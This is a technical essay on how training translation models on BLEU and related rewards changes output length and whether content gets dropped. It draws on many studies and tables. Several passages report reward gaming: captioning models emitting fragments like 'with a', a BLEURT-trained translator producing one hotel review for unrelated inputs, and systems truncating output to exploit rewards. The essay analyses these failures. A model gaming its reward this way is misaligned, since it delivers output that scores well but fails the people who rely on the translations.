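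Still, Edunov and colleagues observed that BLEU varies more among the candidates for a short sentence than among those for a long one, so short sentences dominate the updates without rescaling. In one experiment, they rescaled by dividing by the gap between the best and worst score.

### Group averages in current methods

GRPO also subtracts the average reward of each group of outputs and divides by the standard deviation. The result is called the advantage. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFF*, analyse what this does to length. They count each word as a push towards longer output and each end-of-sentence token as a push towards shorter output, with the output's advantage as the strength of the push. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the total simplifies to

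$$\Phi=\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_i L_i$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage of output $i$, $L_i$ its length and $N$ the number of outputs. This is $N$ times the covariance of advantage and length. The museum outputs give −2.4 with plain BLEU and +1.9 with BLEU+1.

Han and colleagues study problems with right and wrong answers, for which the formula becomes

$$\Phi=N\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}\,\left(L_{\text{right}}-L_{\text{wrong}}\right)$$

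where $\mu$ is the share of right answers and the last two terms are the average lengths of right and wrong answers. GRPO then lengthens output only if right answers are longer than wrong ones. They conclude that a model can't gain reward through length alone. For BLEU this is less reassuring, because the score itself depends on length.

The rule assumes that every word in an output gets the same advantage. Han and colleagues' own method breaks this assumption by treating the words before the first mistake in a wrong answer more favourably than the rest. When they gave those words the full credit of a right answer, average length rose to 1,959 tokens, compared with 1,279 under GRPO. They therefore chose a setting without this extra credit, where outputs averaged 1,506 tokens.

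Some versions of GRPO also divide each output's loss by its length. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), this favours brevity among good outputs, because each word of a short one is reinforced more strongly, and length among bad outputs, because each word of a long one is penalised less. The paper reports that the two effects roughly balance in GRPO but not in a variant called GSPO. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that in one small model trained with this division, wrong answers were much longer than right ones, as expected if long, bad outputs are penalised less per word.

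### Mixing in the likelihood loss

Many systems combine BLEU training with ordinary likelihood training, which keeps teaching the model where human translators stop. Suppose comparable references stop at some point with frequency $h$, the model stops there with probability $s$, and stopping scores $D$ more than continuing. Likelihood training pushes the model's preference for stopping by $h-s$, and the policy gradient pushes it by $s(1-s)D$. If the likelihood loss has a weight of 0.3 and the reward a weight of 0.7, the two balance when

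$$0.3\,(s-h)=0.7\,s(1-s)\,D$$

If a third of the references end at a given point and stopping there raises BLEU by 0.01, the model settles at a stopping probability of 33.9%. Without the likelihood loss, the policy gradient would keep raising that probability towards 100%.

How strongly the likelihood loss restrains length depends on the scale of the reward. Wu and colleagues multiplied BLEU by the reference length, which for a 20-word reference would move the balance to 45%. In the museum example, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies differences in reward by about 150, which would move the balance to 83%. A likelihood loss that holds length steady under raw BLEU may therefore have little effect once the rewards are normalised.

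A weight of 0.3 on the likelihood loss was the best setting in both studies that tuned it. Edunov and colleagues compared several combinations on German–English, using five candidates per sentence:

| Training | Test BLEU |
|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 32.21 |
| Minimum risk only | 32.45 |
| Random choice for each sentence | 32.61 |
| Minimum risk only where likelihood has not worsened | 32.79 |
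| Weighted sum, 0.3 likelihood | 32.85 |

The fourth method uses BLEU training only while the model predicts the reference at least as well as a fixed likelihood-trained model. If BLEU training shifts the stopping points too far from those of the reference, the prediction gets worse and the method switches back to likelihood training. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the weighted sum raised BLEU by 0.2 to 0.3 over the policy gradient alone.

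Instead of a likelihood loss, GRPO often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. This penalty should also limit drift, but it keeps the model close to its own earlier output lengths, which may already have been too short. The likelihood loss pulls the model towards the lengths of human translations.

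## What happened to output length in systems trained on BLEU?

When Nakov and colleagues tuned phrase-based systems on BLEU+1, the translations came out 1% to 5% shorter than the references. Neural systems often produce even shorter translations before any training on BLEU, because beam search shortens their output. If BLEU favours translations slightly shorter than the reference, training these systems on it should make their output longer.

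### A system that grew longer

*Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Neubig, 2016) measured output length before and after minimum risk training (MRT) in seven versions of a system that translated scientific papers from Japanese to English. The versions differed in how they computed attention, which weights the source words when the model chooses its next output word, and in how strongly they relied on an automatically built dictionary.

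Neubig decoded each likelihood-trained model twice with a beam size of 5, first without any length correction and then with a word bonus. The bonus multiplied a translation's probability by $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.2, for every word. MRT then continued each model's training with 20 random samples per sentence and Lin and Och's version of BLEU+1, and Neubig decoded the result without the bonus. Each cell gives BLEU and the length ratio:

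| Attention and dictionary | Likelihood | Likelihood with word bonus | MRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product, no dictionary | 22.9, 0.899 | 24.7, 1.009 | 25.7, 0.973 |
| Dot product, weak | 23.0, 0.910 | 24.5, 1.004 | 25.3, 0.992 |
| Dot product, medium | 23.8, 0.914 | 25.1, 1.004 | 25.9, 0.980 |
| Dot product, strong | 23.7, 0.921 | 25.3, 0.996 | 26.2, 0.986 |
| Small network, weak | 23.7, 0.885 | 25.5, 0.979 | 26.9, 0.988 |
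| Small network, medium | 23.7, 0.905 | 25.3, 0.986 | 26.4, 0.977 |
| Small network, strong | 23.9, 0.894 | 25.8, 0.993 | 26.3, 0.973 |
| Last six combined | – | 27.3, 0.998 | 29.3, 0.979 |

MRT lengthened the output of all seven models, but it remained slightly shorter than the references. The model with the shortest output before MRT had the second-longest output afterwards. This suggests that training moved the models towards a common length instead of lengthening each model's output by a fixed amount. That length is close to the one the phrase-based systems reached with BLEU+1.

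On average, MRT raised BLEU by 2.6 points over uncorrected decoding, but the word bonus alone raised it by 1.6. Less than one point of the gain therefore required training on BLEU. Dividing each score by the brevity penalty that its length ratio implies separates the effect of length from that of precision:

| Average of seven models | Length ratio | Brevity penalty | Precision part × 100 | BLEU |
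|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.904 | 0.90 | 26.2 | 23.5 |
| Likelihood with word bonus | 0.996 | 0.99 | 25.3 | 25.2 |
| MRT | 0.981 | 0.98 | 26.6 | 26.1 |

The word bonus made the output longer but lowered precision somewhat, as one would expect if the added words were less likely to match. MRT added nearly as many words, yet precision rose slightly, so the models must have become better at choosing words, or at least at choosing the ones in the reference. MRT also raised RIBES, a metric that mainly compares word order, from 74.7 to 75.7, while the bonus left it almost unchanged at 74.5.

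The reason the MRT output stayed 2% short is less clear. BLEU rewards hedging, which could account for a shortfall of that size, since minimum Bayes risk decoding with BLEU gave output 1% to 5% shorter than random samples. But Neubig used no length correction after MRT, so some of the original beam-search bias may also have remained. Decoding the MRT models with a small word bonus would have helped to separate these two causes. At best, eliminating the shortfall would have added about half a point of BLEU.

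### Long sentences that stayed short

Shen and colleagues obtained much larger gains on Chinese–English, between 5.2 and 7.2 BLEU across five test sets. They also plotted output length against input length. On long sentences, their neural system produced much shorter translations than Moses, a phrase-based system, after both likelihood training and MRT.

They attribute this to the training data, which contained no sentence longer than 50 words. That explanation is plausible for MRT too. A model can learn from a reward to finish a 70-word translation only if it sees such sentences in training, or if what it learns from shorter ones carries over. However, the comparison with Moses doesn't show how much shorter the output was than the references, because Moses's output could have been too long.

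BLEU rose from 33.7 to 40.9 on the 2003 test set, but without length ratios it is hard to know how much of the gain came from length. Yang and colleagues found a length ratio of 0.87 in a different Chinese–English system. If the likelihood-trained model had the same ratio and MRT restored full length at the same precision, removing the brevity penalty would account for 5.4 of the 7.2 points. If the likelihood-trained output was already close to full length, almost all of the gain must have come from precision.

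Shen and colleagues also trained with other scores, which gives some indirect evidence about length. These are results on their validation set. Lower is better for translation edit rate (TER), and the NIST metric is a relative of BLEU that gives more weight to rarer n-grams:

| Training score | BLEU | TER | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 30.48 | 60.85 | 8.26 |
| BLEU | 36.71 | 53.48 | 8.90 |
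| TER | 30.14 | 53.83 | 6.02 |
| NIST | 32.32 | 56.85 | 8.90 |

Training on TER improved TER by 7 points, but BLEU stayed flat and NIST fell sharply. Short output would produce this pattern, because BLEU and NIST, unlike TER, have brevity penalties.

A rough calculation supports that reading. If word order matches, the number of edits is about the longer of the two lengths minus the number of matches. One more word saves an edit with probability $q$, its chance of matching, and adds one if the output has already reached the reference length. So adding words reduces the expected number of edits until the share of plausible references shorter than the output reaches $q$. For BLEU the limit was $q/p$, which is higher because precision $p$ is below 1. With $q = 0.3$ and $p = 0.6$, the best output length exceeds 30% of plausible references under TER and 50% under BLEU. BLEU may therefore be among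 the rewards that shorten output less.

### Length corrections mattered less after training

Google's engineers trained their English–French system on GLEU, with a small weight on the likelihood loss. Their decoder had two corrections for incomplete output. One was length normalisation, whose strength they varied from 0 to 1. The other was a coverage penalty, which lowers the score of a translation if some source words have received little attention by the time it ends. They tried both at various strengths before and after the GLEU training. These are some of the BLEU scores on their development set:

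| Coverage penalty | No normalisation | Strength 0.2 | Strength 0.6 | Strength 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 → 32.0 | 30.7 → 32.1 | 31.1 → 32.2 | 31.1 → 32.2 |
| 0.2 | 31.4 → 32.2 | 31.4 → 32.2 | 31.3 → 32.2 | 30.3 → 32.1 |
| 0.6 | 31.4 → 32.2 | 31.4 → 32.2 | 30.9 → 32.1 | 28.9 → 30.9 |
| 1.0 | 31.4 → 32.2 | 31.3 → 32.1 | 30.6 → 32.0 | 27.2 → 29.5 |

The best corrections added 1.1 points before the training and only 0.2 afterwards. Google's engineers explain that the trained model had already learned to cover the whole source sentence, because leaving parts out or adding extra words would have lowered its reward. Correction alone raised the score nearly two thirds as much as training alone did, about the same share as in Neubig's system.

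The strongest corrections lowered both models' scores, probably by making the output too long. The trained model lost 2.7 points from its best score, compared with 4.2 for the untrained model, so training seems to have made length more stable in both directions.

The gains from training and from decoder tuning overlap, so training appears to help more when the decoder is poorly tuned. With a tuned decoder, Google's training raised English–French test BLEU from 38.95 to 39.92. On English–German, it raised the development score by about 0.4 points, but the test score fell from 24.67 to 24.60.

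GLEU has an explicit recall term, so this result doesn't carry over to BLEU automatically. Donato and colleagues provide a test with sentence-level BLEU as the reward. They trained models for nine translation tasks with four methods: a plain policy gradient, MRT, their own method (MAD), and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient that limits the size of each update. They then decoded with and without length normalisation. Average BLEU over the nine tasks was as follows:

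| Decoding | Likelihood | Policy gradient | PPO | MRT | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam 5, normalised | 26.9 | 26.9 | 27.1 | 27.7 | 28.2 |
| Beam 5, not normalised | 26.3 | 26.2 | 26.6 | 27.6 | 28.1 |
| Beam 50, normalised | 26.2 | 26.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 28.1 |
| Beam 50, not normalised | 23.5 | 23.3 | 25.3 | 27.1 | 27.7 |

With a beam of 50, leaving out normalisation lowered BLEU by 2.7 points for the likelihood-trained models, 0.5 for the MRT models and 0.4 for the MAD models. The drop for PPO was between those of the likelihood-trained and MRT models. Models trained with the plain policy gradient remained as sensitive as the starting models, but their average BLEU hadn't improved either, so the training may have changed them very little.

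Donato and colleagues report no output lengths, but their scores limit how much the length can have changed. If the MAD output was no longer than the references to begin with, making it another 5% shorter would have lowered BLEU by about 1.4 points through the brevity penalty, unless precision rose enough to offset it. The likelihood-trained models' BLEU fell enough to suggest that their output became much shorter. On English–Chinese, it fell from 36.8 to 32.3 at beam 50 without normalisation, while MAD's went from 39.8 to 39.5.

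Pashto, the language with the least training data in the study, was an exception for MAD. Removing normalisation at beam 50 lowered MAD's English–Pashto score from 7.4 to 6.4 and its Pashto–English score from 8.8 to 7.9, while MRT lost at most 0.1 in either direction. So stability depends on the method as well as the reward, at least when data is scarce.

Donato and colleagues also compared rewards on German–English, training every model with MAD. The model trained on GLEU scored 32.2 BLEU and the one trained on sentence-level BLEU scored 32.1, so training on the test metric gave no advantage. The GLEU-trained model also had a lower TER, with 49.1 edits per hundred reference words instead of 50.0. (They cite an older fluency measure called GLEU, but because the reward compares output with a reference, it was more likely Google's version.) Token F1, which weights the precision and recall of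 single words equally, gave 31.9 BLEU. Any differences in length between these models were too small, or too well balanced by precision, to show up in BLEU.

### Reward or sharpening?

These results fit a preference for nearly complete output, but they could have another cause. MRT learns mostly from random samples, and in Müller and Sennrich's likelihood-trained models, random samples were within 2.5% of the reference length. Only beam search made the output much shorter. Training could therefore lengthen beam-search output by concentrating probability on complete translations, without making the average sample longer.

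Suppose a model gives each word of a good 20-word translation a probability of 0.6. Ignoring the end-of-sentence token, the translation's log-probability is −10.2, slightly below the −10.1 of the empty translation in Murray and Chiang's rowing example. If training raises the probability of each word to 0.7, the log-probability rises to −7.1, and the complete translation scores well above the empty one. Anything that makes the model more confident at every step would have this effect, whether or not the reward contains a brevity penalty.

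Choshen and colleagues attribute much of the gain from reinforcement learning to a sharpening of the model's next-word probabilities. In their German–English experiment, a BLEU reward raised the BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73, and a constant reward raised it to 30.72. The average entropy of the next-word probabilities, a measure of the model's uncertainty, fell from 3.45 to 2.82 after training on BLEU.

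A constant reward doesn't indicate which outputs are better, and its update averages to zero over all possible samples. Single updates still tend to sharpen the distribution, because the model mostly samples words that already have high probability and the update raises it further. In simulations with a constant reward, one update was far more likely to raise the total probability of the ten most probable words than to lower it. By this account, a system could lose its beam-search bias without learning anything about length from BLEU.

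When Kiegeland and Kreutzer adapted a model from news to talks, the constant reward sharpened the model even more than a BLEU reward did but didn't improve the translations. Training the model on its own output had the same result. Allowing negative rewards, which lower the probability of poor samples, helped a good deal. Subtracting a running average from the reward raised the policy gradient's score from 22.6 to 24.5.

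Choshen and colleagues saw the opposite of this last result. When they subtracted a constant baseline, their model didn't learn at all, which they took as a sign that the reward wasn't driving the improvement. The reason may again be that their model was trained further on familiar data and had little left to learn.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer's best evidence on length comes from widening the beam. In the adaptation experiment, the starting model lost 0.25 BLEU when the beam went from 5 to 50. None of the versions with a BLEU reward lost more than 0.02, and several gained slightly. The constant-reward version also lost 0.25.

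This does not establish that an informative reward is necessary to remove the bias, because the constant-reward model scored exactly the same as the starting model at every beam size and may have hardly changed. In the experiment without a change of domain, the constant reward barely sharpened the model and again left most of the beam loss in place. Neither comparison therefore isolates the effect of sharpening on length. A more direct test would match the two kinds of training for sharpness and then compare output lengths at several beam sizes.

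I think the reward probably caused part of the change in length. Sharpening alone doesn't readily explain why precision rose in Neubig's experiment while the output grew longer, or why seven models with different starting lengths all ended up just below the reference length. But Neubig didn't run a constant-reward control, so it remains uncertain how much the reward and sharpening each contributed.

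### When training on BLEU changes nothing

Some systems show no effect on length because the model selected after BLEU training is the one training started from. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, took likelihood-trained models for six translation directions and continued training them with MRT on several metrics. They kept the version that scored best on the training metric. For BLEU, this was the starting model on English–German and English–Chinese. In the other four directions, the best version came after 50 to 200 steps of MRT, compared with at least 40,000 steps of likelihood training.

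Where the starting model was the best version, output length was by definition unchanged. Yan and colleagues expected this early stop because they had already used BLEU to choose among the likelihood-trained models. That can't be the whole explanation, since choosing a checkpoint by BLEU optimises the metric much less strongly than training on it. Training on BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context, raised English–German BLEU by 0.7%, so BLEU still had some room to improve. Their candidates came from a beam of 12 and may have been too similar for the model to learn much from them.

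Better starting models may also leave less room for improvement. According to the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), it is hard to use reinforcement learning to improve systems that have newer architectures and use back-translation, which creates extra training pairs by translating target-language text into the source language. If a strong system already produces output of about the right length, it cannot make the largest and easiest gain seen in Neubig's experiment.

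Training on other metrics changed the models much more and made some of them fail badly. After Yan and colleagues trained an English–German model on BLEURT, a neural metric that learned from human ratings, the model produced the same enthusiastic hotel review for 689 of 3,003 test sentences and a nearly identical one for another 386. These reviews scored well even against unrelated references. A German–English model trained on BARTScore, which uses a language model's probabilities as a quality score, often only repeated the word "Mallorca".

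BLEU rules out such universal translations because an output must share words with the reference to score well. It also discourages padding to some extent. When Yan and colleagues trained on a recall version of BARTScore, they found suffixes that the model could attach to a correct translation without lowering its score. Under BLEU, a single unmatched word beyond a 20-word reference lowers the score by about 5%.

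Adding the likelihood loss to BLEURT training prevented the collapse when each objective had a weight of around one half. Combining BLEURT with BERTScore also prevented it. In both cases, a signal tied to individual words limited how far the output could differ from the references in content, and presumably in length.

### Language models with BLEU in the reward

Researchers have since put BLEU into the rewards of general-purpose language models, mostly using GRPO. These experiments say more about quality than about length. Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MT-R1-Zero*, trained models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family to write out their reasoning and then translate between Chinese and English. The reward was 1 for the correct format plus a quality score, which was BLEU, COMETKiwi or the sum of both. COMETKiwi is a neural metric that judges a translation from the source without a reference.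 These are the results for the model with 3 billion parameters:

| Reward | Chinese–English: BLEU | Chinese–English: COMETKiwi | English–Chinese: BLEU | English–Chinese: COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.3 | 64.9 | 15.9 | 52.1 |
| BLEU | 21.5 | 66.3 | 33.7 | 60.6 |
| COMETKiwi | 18.4 | 70.3 | 24.3 | 69.8 |
| Both | 22.5 | 68.8 | 36.3 | 65.1 |

The model trained on both scores got a higher BLEU score than even the one trained on BLEU alone. Some of the improvement in all three probably came from learning to follow instructions, because the starting model had no instruction training.

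Training the larger model (7 billion parameters) with the BLEU reward raised its Chinese–English BLEU score from 18.2 to 23.6 but lowered its COMETKiwi score from 68.3 to 65.4. Missing content could have caused the COMETKiwi drop, but so could clumsy wording or mistranslation, so we can't tell from these scores whether the output became shorter.

Feng and colleagues removed the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model because they found it kept the model from exploring different response lengths. But a response includes the reasoning as well as the translation, and a model can write much less reasoning without changing the translation's length. Response length is therefore a poor substitute for the length ratio in systems that write out reasoning.

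Feng and colleagues computed BLEU with sacreBLEU, which by default gives zero to any output of fewer than four tokens. This is a problem when the reference is very short, but such references should have been rare because they had removed all sentences of fewer than 30 characters from the training data. A developer who trains on short texts, such as menus or chat messages, would need to be more careful with this default.

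Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *RIVAL*, used BLEU less directly. They trained a reward model to distinguish strong translations from weak ones and to predict BLEU, then trained a Qwen translator on its scores, repeating the cycle several times. Because the reward model predicted BLEU, they could train the translator without a reference for each sentence. The brevity penalty would affect the translator only to the extent that the reward model had learned to recognise short output.

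Without the added BLEU prediction, English–Chinese BLEU fell from 33.3 to 30.1 over three rounds, although COMETKiwi rose. With it, BLEU rose from 34.8 to 39.4, and COMETKiwi rose as well.

In an earlier experiment with film and video subtitles, where the reward didn't include BLEU, Li and colleagues saw no significant abnormality in translation length, yet the model had started to add content that wasn't in the source. A length ratio near 1 doesn't prove that a translation is complete, because invented words can replace missing ones.

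BLEU has also worked as a reward outside translation. In *BLEUBERI* (2025), models trained to follow instructions with a BLEU reward performed about as well as models trained with a learned reward model. Random rewards brought no meaningful gain, which supports Kiegeland and Kreutzer's view that the content of the reward matters. But this work is weak evidence about translation length, because a good answer to an open question can be much shorter or longer than the reference.

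BLEU may not be an option for languages with few reference translations. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained models covering 101 languages with GRPO and a reward that needs only the source text. The main part of the reward was MetricX, a neural metric that runs from −25 (worst) to 0 (best). They found that MetricX could miss both omissions and additions. For example, one Chinese translation still scored −2.05 despite an invented clause about athletes not having to worry about safety.

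To discourage this, Liu and colleagues added a score based on word alignment, which pairs source words with output words of similar meaning. With $A$ aligned pairs, $m$ source words and $n$ output words, the score is

$$F=\frac{2A}{m+n}$$

Leaving source words untranslated keeps $A$ low, and surplus words raise $n$. By the same calculation as for chrF-1, adding a word raises the score if its chance of adding an aligned pair is more than half the current score. The source is known when the model translates, so, unlike BLEU, this part of the reward does not encourage hedging against an unknown reference length.

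## Does training on BLEU cut off or drop content?

A translation can be shorter than its reference and still be complete, so whether BLEU training removes content depends on how the output got shorter.

A system may drop content by stopping early. *Neural Machine Translation with Adequacy-Oriented Learning* (Kong, Tu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a Chinese sentence about a driver trapped in a car and rescued by firefighters. The paper's likelihood-trained system produced only "The 26-year-old driver was trapped inside the vehicle", omitting the rescue.

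A translation may also omit a phrase mid-sentence. *Otem&Utem* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) quotes one that asks the United States for "a clear view on in the middle east", where the Chinese source has "peace in the Middle East". This translation scored 46.33 BLEU, slightly more than one that contained "peace" twice (45.83).

A shorter translation may also say the same thing in fewer words. Lakew, Di Gangi and Federico (2019), in *Controlling the Output Length of Neural Machine Translation*, trained a system to translate English into more compact Italian. For "how much this would restrict freedom", it shortened "quanto questo avrebbe limitato la libertà" to "quanto limitasse la libertà". The shorter version keeps the meaning because it drops only a pronoun that Italian doesn't need and replaces a two-word verb form with a one-word form.

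### What the length ratio hides

If a system translates twenty sentences whose references have 25 words each, and its output is 2% too short, the output is missing ten words out of 500. Every second translation may lack one word, perhaps an article, or a single translation may lack all ten.

The corpus-level brevity penalty is 0.98 whether the missing words are spread out or all come from one sentence. Averaging sentence-level penalties barely distinguishes the two cases, giving 0.980 for the first and 0.976 for the second. Length ratios for individual sentences would reveal the damaged translation, but papers rarely report them.

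Lakew and colleagues' results show that the average length ratio can be a misleading guide to whether a system drops content. One of their methods labelled each training sentence as short, normal or long relative to its source, and then requested short output. Another gave the model the number of characters remaining. On English–Italian, the labelled system had a length ratio of 0.98 and mostly shortened by rephrasing. Judges preferred the ordinary system's translation in 22% of comparisons and the shorter one in 18%, and rated the rest equal. The character countdown had a ratio of 1.00, but Lakew and colleagues report that it produced sentences with missing information.

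### What a missing word costs

BLEU counts matches, so the cost of leaving out a word depends on its position and its neighbours, and its meaning is irrelevant. Suppose the reference is "the minister said the new tax will not apply to small firms", and a system reproduces it with something missing:

| Missing words | BLEU |
|---|---|
| "not" | 0.743 |
| the second "the" | 0.743 |
| "small firms" | 0.819 |

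Dropping "not" reverses the sentence's meaning but lowers BLEU exactly as much as dropping an article, because each omission breaks the same number of n-grams. Cutting off the last two words lowers BLEU less than either omission because it breaks no n-grams. So when a system could have produced the right words, BLEU penalizes a gap in the middle more than an early stop.

A real system is unsure of some words, and deleting a word that wouldn't have matched loses nothing but length. The next table takes a 12-word reference and one doubtful word, and compares including it with leaving it out. The last column gives the chance of a match above which including the word pays:

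| Position of the doubtful word | Right | Wrong | Left out | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle, all other words match | 1.000 | 0.735 | 0.743 | 3% |
| End, all other words match | 1.000 | 0.904 | 0.913 | 10% |
| Middle, words on both sides wrong | 0.545 | 0.531 | 0.537 | 39% |

A single rare name in an otherwise correct sentence is worth guessing, because a correct guess joins up the n-grams on both sides. The incentive to omit is strongest where doubtful words cluster, as in a long unfamiliar name, a string of technical terms, or an ending that the model has already started to word differently from the reference. (The break-even chances would be higher if the output were already long enough without the word.)

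Omitting a whole clause that the system could translate lowers BLEU a lot. Kong and colleagues give an example in which a company chairman announces his resignation and says it is best for the company. Their likelihood-trained system omitted his reason and scored 36.2 BLEU, while a system trained to cover the source included it and scored 58.8. BLEU training should therefore restore such clauses, provided the model samples the complete version often enough to learn from it.

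Yang and Zhang's group had two annotators rate how much each of four neural systems left untranslated. Systems with higher BLEU tended to leave out less (correlation −0.92), but with only four systems the result wasn't statistically significant.

### What human judges found

Shen and colleagues asked two people to compare a likelihood-trained model's translations of 100 Chinese sentences before and after minimum risk training (MRT), without telling them which was which. One judge rated the MRT translation better in 54% of cases and worse in 22%. The other rated it better in 53% and worse in 25%.

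The evaluators judged overall quality, so their votes don't show how often content was dropped or restored. In one published example, the reference mentions "two senate foreign affairs policy assistants". The likelihood-trained model wrote "a chinese foreign office assistant policy assistant", which leaves out both the number and the Senate. The MRT model's translation included both.

Omission was already a serious problem in likelihood-trained translation systems before anyone trained them on BLEU, so BLEU training had missing content to restore. *Modeling Coverage for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) reports a human evaluation in which one such system failed to translate 25% of the source words adequately.

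A less favourable result comes from Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond BLEU*. They trained systems from four languages into English by maximum likelihood, and then continued training with MRT on either BLEU or their own reward, SimiLe. SimiLe compares the meaning of output and reference by averaging vectors that represent their word pieces and measuring the angle between the averages. It also includes a length penalty:

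$$\text{SimiLe}=\left(e^{\,1-\frac{\max(r,c)}{\min(r,c)}}\right)^{0.25}\times\text{similarity}$$

where $r$ and $c$ are again the lengths of the reference and the output. Without the penalty, the model produced long, repetitive sentences. A penalty on long output alone made it favour short ones, so the final version penalizes both. It is mild compared with BLEU's brevity penalty, taking off 3% when the output is 10% short, where BLEU takes off about 11%.

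Translators rated 200 sentences per language from 0 to 5 for how well they conveyed the information in the reference:

| Source language | Likelihood | BLEU | SimiLe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| German | 0.93 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Russian | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.31 |
| Turkish | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |

BLEU training raised test BLEU in all four languages but lowered the rating translators gave in three. The differences from likelihood training are small, and Wieting and colleagues mark none of them as significant. All the systems were poor. Each had fewer than 300,000 training pairs, and a rating of 1 means that the topic is right but the meaning is different. BLEU rose by at most 0.6 points, compared with about 7 in Shen and colleagues' experiment, and this small gain may explain why the translators saw so little benefit.

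Wieting and colleagues also compared the systems' F1 scores for different kinds of words. Averaged over the four languages, training on SimiLe beat training on BLEU by 1.5 points on numbers and about 0.65 on names, but by only 0.03 on determiners such as "the". This is what one would expect if BLEU training neglected rare, informative words. But a wrong name lowers F1 as well as a missing one, so the scores don't show whether words were dropped. The comparison also leaves out the likelihood-trained system, so SimiLe may have improved these words more than BLEU training did, rather than BLEU training having made them worse.

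In one example from Wieting and colleagues, the reference is "Workers have begun to clean up in Röszke". The BLEU-trained system produced "Workers are beginning to clean up workers", which scored 29.2 BLEU. The SimiLe-trained system kept Röszke but moved it to the front of the sentence, and scored 26.0. The translation without Röszke is only one word shorter than the reference, so the loss would barely change even a per-sentence length ratio. They chose this pair because the two metrics disagreed strongly about it, so it is weak evidence of how often such losses occur.

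### The closest test of missing meaning

Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, came nearest to measuring dropped content. They asked crowd workers to compare translations for coverage, meaning how much of the source's information each one retained. One model had only likelihood training. The other had further training on smoothed BLEU, with a loss that raises the best of ten beam-search candidates above the worst. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided:

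| Source language | BLEU-trained model covers more | Equal | Starting model covers more |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 23% | 68% | 9% |
| Russian | 26% | 49% | 26% |
| Japanese | 16% | 71% | 13% |
| Combined | 22% | 63% | 16% |

The starting model didn't win more often than the BLEU-trained model in any of the three languages, as it should have if BLEU training had regularly cut off or dropped content. But with 50 sentences per language, the BLEU-trained model won only roughly 33 comparisons to 24 overall, a gap that chance could easily produce. The workers mostly compared the translations with the reference instead of the source, and they may have counted a mistranslated phrase as missing meaning. The training had also changed only 3.4 tokens per translation on average.

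Shu and colleagues conclude that training on BLEURT, the learned metric, improves coverage. Their combined figures are 23% for BLEURT and 17% for the starting model, almost the same margin as for BLEU.

MRT also seems to reduce the number of fluent translations that have nothing to do with the source, the most complete loss of content. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German–English models on medical texts and tested them on other material, including subtitles and the Koran. One model translated a verse about not listening to deniers as "Do not drive or use machines."

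Two annotators found such hallucinations in 35% of one likelihood-trained model's translations of unfamiliar sentences, and in 29% after MRT on smoothed BLEU. For a stronger starting model, the share fell from 33% to 26%. Wang and Sennrich attribute the drop to training on the model's own output, which removes exposure bias. They didn't test a reward other than BLEU or count partial omissions, so a model could hallucinate less and still skip more phrases.

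### Early stopping in image captions

The clearest case of a word-overlap reward cutting sentences off comes from image captioning. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2016) used a policy gradient with CIDEr-D, which compares a caption's n-grams with those of human captions and gives rarer ones more weight. When the score ignored the end-of-sentence token, the model gained reward by producing fragments such as "with a" and "and a", despite CIDEr-D's safeguards against such gaming. Counting the token as a word in both the output and the references eliminated the problem.

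*Consensus-based Sequence Training for Video Captioning* (2017) reports the same fault, with captions such as "a woman is talking to a", and the same remedy.

BLEU usually ignores the end-of-sentence token too, but counting it would be a less reliable remedy with BLEU. In the tax example, counting the token lowers the score of the version that stops at "apply to" from 0.82 to 0.76. In the museum example, where the system's ending doesn't match the reference, the version that breaks off after "for" still scores best.

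### Omissions in current systems

Nobody appears to have marked individual omissions in the same system's output before and after BLEU training. Kong and colleagues came close in 2018. They trained a model with MRT on BLEU and had judges rate the adequacy of several other models, but they reported only BLEU for the MRT model. The claim that BLEU training drops content therefore rests on BLEU's formula and on length ratios.

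*Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) compares a BLEU reward with one based on sentence meaning for Tibetan and Chinese. The BLEU-trained model scored lower on automatic similarity (0.64 against 0.72), but this doesn't show whether it dropped content, because worse wording could also lower the score.

*CAT-Translate* (2026), a family of Japanese–English models with BLEU among its rewards, adds a length penalty when a translation is more than 20% shorter or longer than the reference. Below half the reference length, the whole reward becomes zero. This should prevent severe truncation, but a translation could still drop a 15-word sentence from a 100-word paragraph without triggering the added penalty.

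Rewards other than BLEU can also encourage a system to drop content. *Hy-MT2* (2026) uses a language model to find translation errors, including omissions, but still needs a length penalty to stop the system from exploiting the reward by truncating sentences. In *Hierarchical Policy Optimization for Simultaneous Translation of Unbounded Speech* (2026), training a live speech translator mainly on MetricX made its output more fluent and adequate but slightly increased the risk of omission.

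The missing experiment looks feasible. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a suitable procedure in which annotators mark each omission in the source text, because the missing content does not appear in the translation. *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary* (2022) describes an automatic way to detect omissions without a reference translation.

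The effect might also be large enough to detect. *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (2026) reports that in human annotations of systems from the 2024 WMT translation evaluation, omissions made up 0.2% of the text in one language pair and 1.1% in another. If BLEU training shortened such a system's output by 2%, and all of that were lost content, the omission rate would rise to roughly three to eleven times its former level.
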